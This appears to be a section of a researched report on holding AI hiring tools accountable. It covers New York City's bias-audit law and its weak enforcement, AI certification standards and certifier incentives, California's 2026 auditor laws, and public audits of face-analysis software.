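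The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students found the search slow and frustrating, and often gave up without finding anything after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. They did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants.

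Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers in the sample the law covered, so it doesn't follow that 95% of them broke it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency in Barcelona, comes close to drawing that conclusion when it describes the sample as "391 covered employers". An employer with no published audit might not use a hiring tool, or might give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It might never have heard of the law. It might also have commissioned an audit and not published the results, which would be a breach if it still used the tool.

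Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders find no evidence of compliance but cannot tell whether the employer had to comply. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may well have been right, but the researchers could not check how much weight each employer's recruiters gave to a score.

The sample came mostly from employers of graduates, and the search took place only four months after enforcement began, but compliance did not improve much later in the first year. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cited a public tracker that listed 25 companies with published audits, two of which had since removed them. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told the news service that the law "has no teeth" and that so few audits probably indicated low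 compliance.

### Why the published results look good

Some of the 18 audits were duplicates, because several employers had posted the same report as their vendor. The 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of them below 0.8. The paper also puts the share above 0.8 at 96%, which does not match these counts. Wright and colleagues consider it unlikely that most hiring tools meet the four-fifths rule, and suspect instead that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones.

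Interviews for a companion study support their suspicion. Auditors said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool but declined to publish it. Auditors have a commercial interest in persuading people that tools need auditing, but they are also among the few people who see unpublished results. One employer took down an audit that had reported ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may simply have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply to the researchers' inquiry.

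An employer with a ratio of 0.70 has good reason not to publish it. Publishing it could help applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than a city fine that few employers expect to pay. The federal risk has fallen now that the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact, so employers have less reason to hide a bad ratio or to improve it.

### What auditors said about their work

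*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The researchers also read the 46 public comments on the third draft of the city's rules. Civil society groups wanted to remove the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep them, and the city did. The rulemaking page, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), includes other requests to narrow the law, such as one to delete "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition.

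Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think it worked well. They had particular trouble getting data, because the law imposes duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them. Confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers caused further delays. One auditor said the firm had to be "aggressive" with a vendor to get what it needed.

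Records of sex and ethnicity were often missing. Some clients had never collected them and wrongly believed that this made bias impossible. The rules forbid auditors from guessing a person's group, but interviewees said some auditors still inferred it from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up half the American population.

An auditor can also choose which records to test. One told Groves and colleagues that if the firm were acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The auditor said the firm would never do this, but someone reading a published table could not tell whether another firm had.

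The interviews took place in the first six months of enforcement, when everybody was still learning how the rules worked, and some well-known auditors declined to take part. But Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) later reported similar difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They encountered problems with the data, the groups covered and the metrics while building software to produce these audits at the auditing firm Eticas.

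### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register and employers publish the reports in different places and formats. Some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

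The team found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. These figures suggest a gap, but its size is unclear because much of that software may fall outside the law's definition.

Missing demographic data seriously weakened the audits. In the table above, women have an impact ratio of 0.83. Suppose another 100 people had applied without stating their sex and 20 of them advanced. An auditor could leave them out and still report 0.83, but if all 100 were women, the true ratio would be 0.79, below the four-fifths threshold. This is the worst case, and the group would more likely include both men and women. Even so, Gerchick and colleagues found that many audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule once they accounted for people of unknown sex or race.

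They also criticise reports that combine data in ways a reader cannot separate. The rules let an employer pool its records with those of other employers that use the same model. Pooling helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a reliable test. But an employer whose own ratio is 0.70 could publish a pooled figure of 0.90 that mostly describes other companies' applicants. Some auditors used "test data" instead of records of the tool's real use, which Gerchick and colleagues found problematic in some cases.

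The Barcelona study shows how combined figures can mislead. Between 2017 and 2022, women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, but the impact ratios for shortlisting were only 0.79 for jobs with mid-level salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs. New York's auditors must test selection at whatever stage the employer uses the tool, including shortlisting, so *Applied and Filtered* goes too far in saying that a New York audit would have found no discrimination. However, the required table has no rows for salary or working hours, so an auditor could still miss a gap confined to mid-salary or full-time jobs.

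### The state's audit of the city

DCWP mainly enforces consumer protection law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head at the time told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for Local Law 144. She added that it had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

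In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, is the fullest public summary of the findings. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but law firms describe the main findings the same way.

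The Comptroller's staff examined the period from July 2023 to June 2025. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few in that time. The staff made test calls to 311, the city's general hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to send the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

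Even a hotline that worked perfectly might have received few complaints. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that used a tool without meeting the requirements. But applicants usually learn about a tool from the notice, so someone who never got the notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was used.

DCWP had also checked 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has proved these breaches, and one company may account for several, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law.

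The choice of companies matters more. DCWP took the 32 from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had published audits, so they were probably among the more conscientious employers in the city. Because neither review tested employers that had published nothing, the extent of non-compliance remains unknown.

DCWP's staff rarely used their own formal procedures for investigations. They also made little use of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help decide whether a tool was covered. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had concentrated on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, closer reviews of audits and, where useful, demonstrations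 of the tools.

However, DCWP refused to investigate why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had the power to investigate on its own initiative, although Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no such power.

### A tougher agency in 2026

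Soon after this reply, Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, who had run the consumer protection bureau at the Federal Trade Commission, as the agency's new commissioner. In February DCWP (2026) announced inspections and sent notices to more than 270 employment agencies as part of a campaign against predatory practices. The campaign did not focus on hiring software, but it showed that the agency was willing to act without waiting for complaints. By April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was advising companies to reassess how they complied with the city's rules.

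DCWP also received more money and staff and set up a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). In November, the law firm advised companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools, but no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by then. The agency's best-known initiatives under Levine have concerned prices and subscriptions, and it is unclear whether hiring tools will get the same attention.

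### The case for the law

Some auditors think critics expect too much of a first attempt. One told Groves and colleagues that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better." Others said the law had given clients a reason to document their systems and had led staff outside the technical teams to discuss how the company used AI. One auditor said clients went through something like the stages of grief, first insisting the data must be wrong and eventually accepting the result. These auditors were describing their own paying clients, who had agreed to an audit.

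Vendors and hiring platforms had argued that the draft rules were too broad and onerous, and one vendor said the 10-day notice would burden employers. There is also a reasonable argument for the narrow definition, since a tool whose score a recruiter weighs alongside other evidence has less power over an applicant than one that rejects people automatically. Wright and colleagues accept that the exemption may encourage employers to rely less on their tools. But the exemption means two people assessed by the same classifier can have different rights, depending on how each employer describes its process.

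### Would better enforcement be enough?

A better hotline, more staff and regular checks would fix some of the problems the Comptroller identified. Investigators could ask to see how recruiters use a score, which would prove that some cases of null compliance are breaches and others are exempt. Fines would also make it riskier to hide an unfavourable audit.

They would do little for the applicants in group B. Even if every covered employer obeyed the law, the employer in the hiring example would publish its ratio of 0.70, send the notices and continue as before. The vendor, which is better placed to change the classifier, would still have no duty under the law. The city's jurisdiction over vendors based elsewhere is limited, so a state or national law might work better.

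Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover every system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and that employers be required to file audits in one public place. These changes would make breaches much easier to find. The researchers also suggest a minimum impact ratio but, like Tutt's proposed standard, this could prohibit even a perfect classifier.

Other states have borrowed only parts of New York's approach. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Courts there may consider whether an employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. This addresses the outcome more directly than requiring employers to publish a ratio, but Illinois has postponed its detailed rules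 on notices.

### Did any hiring tool change?

None of the three academic studies shows that a vendor or employer made a classifier fairer because of Local Law 144, and the Comptroller's staff examined enforcement, not the tools. The clearest reported change in behaviour came from an employer that told Wright and colleagues it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That choice keeps any bias in the tools out of those decisions, but applicants could be better or worse off with human recruiters, whose selection rates the law does not require anyone to publish.

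Changes over time are hard to study from the annual audits because employers have overwritten old reports, withheld others and pooled their data with different companies. If a classifier's ratio rose from 0.70 in one year to 0.85 in the next, the cause could be a change the vendor made, a different pool of companies or different applicants. To tell which, researchers would need each employer's own records and a history of changes to the model, and the law makes neither public.

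The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The research could provide some of the missing evidence, although a study of employees may reveal little about applicants rejected by a tool.

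## Can certification tell good systems from bad ones?

New York's law requires employers to publish numbers but leaves applicants to work out whether a tool is any good. Certification is supposed to spare people that work. A third party checks a person, organisation or product against a standard and formally states that it meets the standard. An employer that can't test a hiring classifier could then buy a certified one. How much the employer learns from the certificate depends first on what the certifier examined, which often was not the classifier itself.

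### Certifying a person

Professional certificates for AI work mostly test knowledge. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), for example, awards the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional credential. Candidates sit a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as AI law and risk management, and holders have to keep up their training. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme certifies both professionals and products.

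An employer hiring someone to run its bias tests could reasonably prefer a candidate who has passed a certification exam. But the certificate doesn't show that the holder has ever made a classifier fairer, or that a manager would let them delay a launch. Developers don't need the certificate to build a hiring tool, so one who loses it can keep working, just as a member can after ACM expels them.

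### Certifying an organisation's processes

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for organisations that develop, sell or use AI. Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published it in December 2023. ISO (2023) says the standard offers a way to manage AI risks across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications."

The full text of ISO/IEC 42001, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces unchanged, leaves most of the important decisions to the organisation. The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system covers. It then sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assesses its risks against those criteria and chooses controls to reduce them. An annex lists controls to consider, and the organisation may leave some out if it records its reasons.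 Its own management approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

Suppose a vendor sells a customer service chatbot as well as the classifier in the hiring example. It could seek a certificate that covers only the chatbot. If it includes the classifier, it could decide that any impact ratio above 0.65 is acceptable, measure 0.70 and record that its managers accepted the remaining risk. The certifier could object if the vendor had skipped the assessment, ignored its own criteria or overlooked a law that set a stricter limit, but the standard itself sets no minimum ratio.

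Certification does make some kinds of neglect harder. The vendor must assess how its systems, and foreseeable misuse of them, could affect individuals, groups and society, so it could not consider only its own legal and financial risks. It must also conduct internal audits and correct failures. Rejected applicants may never see the impact assessment, though, because the vendor decides which interested parties can see it.

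IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* calls ISO/IEC 42001 "light on detail". *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, from the certifier ERM CVS, tells customers that a certificate "does not guarantee specific AI performance outcomes", but adds that it shows a client is actively assessing and controlling risks such as bias. A certificate also does not replace the EU's conformity assessment, because the standard concerns an organisation's practices while the AI Act targets individual systems, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* points out.

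### Who checks the certifier?

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers and for the accreditation bodies that check whether certifiers are competent and impartial (ISO, 2025). The American accreditation body ANAB lists the standard among its requirements for certifiers in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*.

The final draft from ISO (2025) prohibits certifiers from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers cannot recommend specific solutions or carry out clients' internal audits, even under another name. They may still teach general courses open to the public and check whether a client is ready for its audit. The draft also requires certifiers to have enough insurance and to assemble teams that understand the client's technology and business. A team that knows image recognition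 may therefore need help to audit a company that screens CVs.

These rules address the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a certifier approves its own advice, but they still let the client choose and pay the certifier. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* advertises the standard, training, a pre-certification assessment and certification, all from the same company. The draft's rules allow such a combination within limits, but a certifier with several products to sell has another reason to keep a client happy.

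### Certifying a product

IEEE's CertifAIEd product certification comes closer to evaluating the classifier itself. Assessors authorised by IEEE examine transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Vienna was the first city to earn the certification.

Even here, the assessment largely concerns how people made the product. IEEE says that it examines "ethics governance" during design and implementation, and that the mark demonstrates the organisation's "effort" to offer a more trustworthy system. Volunteers with backgrounds in law, computing, auditing and other fields developed the bias criteria in 16 workshops. According to IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022), they produced a diagram of factors that help or harm ethical accountability. An assessor who works through such factors may well notice that a vendor never questioned its training labels,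 but the mark does not guarantee any particular selection rate or error rate.

IEEE also has a technical standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024. Developers who follow it keep a "bias profile", a record of whom the system affects, how well the data represents them and what the developers did about the risks they found. AI Standards Hub describes the standard as a set of methods for showing what developers did to tackle harmful bias. Developers can follow it without going through CertifAIEd. Conforming to it shows that they looked for bias and documented the search, but not how much bias they found acceptable.

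Any product certificate can also go out of date as soon as the vendor retrains the classifier.

### Why certify at all?

Peter Cihon and three colleagues argue for certification in *AI Certification* (2021). A vendor knows much more about its classifier than a buyer does. If buyers can't tell careful vendors from careless ones, they have little reason to pay extra for care, and careful vendors lose business to cheaper competitors. A reliable certificate would let careful vendors prove their claims and recover the cost of testing. It would also give companies a reason to put ethical principles into practice, which the principles alone don't provide.

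Cihon and colleagues warn of two common failures. A company may obtain the certificate without really adopting the practices behind it, or it may adopt them faithfully and still not achieve the scheme's purpose. For example, a vendor could complete every fairness review and still sell a classifier with a ratio of 0.70. Because AI changes quickly, they recommend that schemes emphasise criteria that will stay relevant, such as ethics training for developers, and update the technical criteria as needed. This would keep a scheme from becoming obsolete, but it may make the second failure more likely, because training developers affects an applicant's chance of an interview only indirectly.

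*Certification systems for machine learning* (2022), by Kira Matus and Michael Veale, looks to sustainability labels for precedents. A shopper can't tell how a coffee farm treated its workers, even after drinking the coffee. An employer has a similar problem judging a hiring tool, because it seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done. Both products also pass through a long chain of companies, often in several countries, so a certifier that visits only the last company may miss problems earlier in the chain.

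Timber schemes deal with long supply chains by certifying the companies that handle the wood as well as the forest it comes from. A comparable scheme for hiring tools would have to follow the data and the model from the original developer to the vendor and on to the employer. It would also have to account for retraining, a problem timber certifiers don't have.

### How much does a buyer learn from a certificate?

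Suppose there are 4,000 hiring tools on the market and 30% of them are unsafe, by an agreed definition. A certifier passes 95% of safe tools and 40% of unsafe ones. If every vendor applies, it certifies 2,660 safe tools and 480 unsafe ones, so about 15% of certified tools are unsafe, half the rate in the whole market. A buyer would therefore benefit from looking for the certificate.

But vendors choose whether to apply, and, as with voluntary codes, those with the worst products may be the most eager. The table shows what happens if all the vendors of unsafe systems apply but some vendors of safe ones do not.

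| | All safe vendors apply | Half of them apply | A quarter of them apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tools with a certificate | 2,660 | 1,330 | 665 |
| Unsafe tools with a certificate | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Share of certified tools that are unsafe | 15% | 27% | 42% |
| Share of uncertified tools that are unsafe | 84% | 33% | 25% |

If half the safe vendors apply, 27% of certified tools are unsafe, compared with 33% of uncertified ones, so the label tells a buyer little. If fewer than about 42% of safe vendors apply, certified tools are more likely to be unsafe than uncertified ones. The certifier treats applicants the same way however many safe vendors apply, so nobody could detect the problem by checking only that treatment.

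A stricter certifier can make up for a poor mix of applicants. If it passed only 10% of unsafe tools, and half the safe vendors applied, about 8% of certified tools would be unsafe. Unsafe vendors would also have less reason to pay for an assessment they would probably fail, which should improve the mix. But a certifier paid by vendors may lose customers if it becomes stricter.

### When a seal attracted worse websites

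Online privacy seals produced a result similar to the one in the last column of the table. TRUSTe certified the privacy policies of websites and let those sites display its seal. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

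Certified sites might have done worse because they were more complicated and asked users for more information, but the difference remained when Edelman compared commercial sites of similar complexity. The ratings covered more than privacy, so a site could follow its privacy policy and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But few visitors would have realised that a site with a trust seal could still send them spam.

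Edelman blamed lax checking, which let untrustworthy sites get TRUSTe's seal easily. Sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which admitted members more carefully, were slightly more trustworthy than average. The Federal Trade Commission later accused TRUSTe of failing to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

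### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make a certifier more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement with 473 factories.

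Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had therefore reported at least 52 of every 59 offending plants as within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

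Auditors in the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Plants responded to the more accurate reports by reducing their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. If a similar reform reduced the certifier's pass rate for unsafe hiring tools from 40% to 8%, only about 7% of certified tools would be unsafe, even if half the safe vendors did not seek certification.

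Because the researchers randomised which plants got the new arrangement, differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the result. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each change contributed. An instrument can measure particulates, and the law set a numerical limit, so a second team could show that an auditor's reading was wrong. AI has neither advantage, so two assessors who disagree about a vendor's "ethics governance" can't settle the question this way.

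### When a process standard worked

A management-system standard may improve results despite limits like those of ISO/IEC 42001. ISO 14001, an older environmental standard, also lets companies set their own goals and sets no limits on pollution. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 large sources of air pollution in the United States and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after they adjusted for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance, and for the possibility that facilities already on course to improve were more likely to seek certification.

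Michael Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (2006) found that ISO 14001 tended to attract companies that already performed well, the opposite of what happened with TRUSTe. Certified facilities also improved more afterwards than the similar uncertified ones he matched them with. Toffel thought independent verification was an important reason. This fits the poor results of the early Responsible Care programme, in which chemical companies assessed themselves.

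Neither study was an experiment, so an unmeasured difference, such as a new manager who cared about pollution, could have led a facility both to seek certification and to cut emissions. American factories also had to report their emissions to the government, which published the figures and could inspect the sites, so a certified company that did nothing about its pollution risked embarrassment. A hiring vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate faces no comparable check in most places, because nobody publishes its error rates. The ISO 14001 results therefore give some reason to hope that ISO/IEC 42001 will work, but they can't show that it will work without public data.

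### What California's two laws do

California has started to regulate the people who check AI systems. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for expert assessors, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

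Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, employ suitable experts and manage conflicts of interest. An assessed company may pay the organisation at market rates, but it can't control the organisation or make payment depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations that, for example, misrepresent their findings.

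AB 1405 applies more widely. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A simple calculation of impact ratios may therefore fall outside the definition.

Registered auditors must give the state a description of their methods, including any standards they use, but may black out trade secrets. They cannot audit their own work or take on a client if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They cannot assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job with the client in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from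 accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not.

Each audit report must explain the results, possible remedies for any failings and what the auditor could not examine. The auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The state may investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules, after giving them a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

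### What remains voluntary

SB 813 does not require any company to hire a verification organisation or have an audit before it develops or uses AI. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", but the requirements in these two laws apply to auditors. The hiring vendor with a ratio of 0.70 can ignore both laws unless it wants an audit or another law requires one.

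Other laws require audits for some AI systems. California's SB 1119, signed the next day, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes this requirement as unique in the United States. In July 2026, Illinois adopted annual audits for large developers of the most advanced models. Neither law covers ordinary hiring classifiers.

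A company that volunteers for an audit gets only a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that an audit followed a recognised standard, but this doesn't settle the case. The first version of the bill would have given developers much more protection by presuming that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could prove otherwise, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

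A strong legal shield would have given safe vendors a reason to apply for certification, which matters a great deal in the worked example. But it would also have attracted unsafe vendors, and each certificate mistakenly given to one would have made it harder for an injured person to win a lawsuit. With a certifier that passes 40% of unsafe systems, legislators were probably right to drop the shield.

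### Arguments for and against the California laws

Supporters say that someone has to decide who is qualified to audit AI before the state can sensibly require audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several earlier California bills that included compulsory independent audits, none of which had become law with that requirement intact by July 2026. Business groups objected to an early version of AB 1405 partly because the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct. The two laws address part of that objection, and a future legislature could build on them.

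Philanthropic and safety groups liked the flexibility. The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) supported both bills. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that independent experts could update standards faster than legislators could amend a statute. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents the law as a response to federal inaction.

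OpenAI supported both bills too, and Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. SB 813 requires little of developers, and OpenAI can afford audits more easily than a start-up can, although a large developer's support doesn't prove that a law is weak.

The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed the bills because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet, another industry group, feared that companies would face conflicting definitions of good practice in different states, which is a reasonable concern for a vendor that sells the same tool nationwide. The final version of SB 813 partly addresses this concern by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable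 and to accept audits done for similar purposes.

The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could know enough to write safety standards for AI in every industry, as a draft of the law would have required. Legislators removed the commission and its two levels of standards. That made the law more practical, but the state will now approve assessors under a statute that doesn't specify how safe a system should be.

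Cost could also be a problem. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the register would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The state will charge auditors fees, which they will probably pass on to clients. A small vendor with a good product may then decide not to apply, which would leave a smaller share of good products among the applicants.

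### Would the Gujarat researchers recognise the problem?

California's rules prohibit several obvious conflicts of interest, but they still have the audited company choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat experiment | California's laws |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | The company chooses |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | The company pays |
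| Rechecks | Independent teams revisit a random sample | The state may investigate after a complaint |
| Reward for accuracy | Extra pay in the second year | None |
| Can a company avoid the audit? | No | Yes, unless another law requires it |

SB 813 usefully bans tying auditors' pay to their findings, but auditors can still feel pressure to report favorably because a client who gets a bad report may hire someone else next year. Auditors in New York also depend on paying clients, some of whom paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

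Relying on complaints is another weakness. The client receives the audit report, and a client that has bought a lenient audit has no reason to complain about it. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct, so a conscientious employee might expose a false report, but random rechecks would not depend on someone coming forward.

An assessor can depend on a company for access as well as money. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website, describes how the research organisation METR investigated an OpenAI security incident using about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. An assessor that needs a company's goodwill to do its work has a reason to preserve that goodwill, even if it charges no fee. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

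Anthropic has proposed something closer to the Gujarat model for the most advanced AI systems. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company suggested that governments fund independent evaluators or arrange a shared fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. California could do something similar with the companion chatbot audits, since operators must undergo them anyway.

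Random assignment of auditors would be harder to introduce if certification were voluntary. A vendor of hiring tools could avoid a strict auditor by declining to be audited, which plants in Gujarat could not do, and the vendors with the most to hide would drop out first. The remaining certificates would be more reliable, but the worst tools would still be sold uncertified. Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors, and there may be only a handful for some kinds of AI.

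### Plans in the United Kingdom and in American health care

The British government has also decided to start with the auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 set out a plan to make AI assurance, the testing and evaluation of AI systems for others, a recognised profession. The government proposed to convene interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills auditors need, in preparation for a later scheme to certify or register them. It preferred this to certifying auditors' methods straight away because technical standards for AI were still immature. It also announced an £11 million fund to develop new ways of testing AI.

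The plan may raise competence, but a professional code would leave assessors dependent on their clients. The record of ACM's code is also not a strong reason to expect that ethical rules alone will change assessors' decisions. A register whose members can lose work for breaking the rules would have more force.

The Joint Commission, an American body that accredits more than 22,000 health care organisations and programmes, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The two planned a voluntary certification based on the guidance for 2026. The guidance asks health care organisations to set up oversight of their AI tools, check them for bias, monitor their performance and report safety problems confidentially.

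This certification would apply to the organisation that uses a tool, not its developer. That makes sense for a classifier that predicts, say, which patients will deteriorate, since its accuracy may vary between hospitals. Hospitals are also used to inspections by the Joint Commission, and many rely on its accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. But they do not need the AI certificate for those payments, so a hospital that monitors its tools badly can decline to apply.

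## Which outside pressures have changed a classifier or its makers' practice?

Companies can decline a voluntary certificate, but it is harder for them to ignore a lawsuit, a bank examiner or a newspaper story about a product's faults. Finding out whether such pressure works requires comparing a classifier, or its makers' practices, before and after. The clearest such comparison concerns software that labels faces as male or female.

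### Testing face analysis in public

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, offered developers software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph of their face. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three products on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

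The products misclassified 6% to 12% of all faces. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the test but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. The pattern was much the same within South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and whose members had a wide range of skin types. This suggests that the pattern was not simply due to the European portraits tending to be sharper than the African ones.

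The companies received the results in December 2017, and the New York Times reported them in February 2018. All three released new versions by the end of June. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Error for darker women, 2017 | Error for darker women, 2018 | Error for lighter men, 2018 |
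|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

Microsoft and Megvii eliminated most of their classifiers' errors on darker-skinned women, and IBM halved its errors. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so worse results for other people did not offset these gains.

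The researchers tested the products twice on the same faces instead of interviewing the people who made them. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first test, provide a rough comparison. In 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the named companies in 2017, so the industry as a whole had not solved the problem in the meantime.

### Did the publicity cause the improvement?

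It probably helped, but the study doesn't show how much. Amazon and Kairos have no scores from 2017, so they may have improved as well, from a worse start. The researchers also chose these two companies for particular reasons, Amazon because it was promoting its software to police forces and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study.

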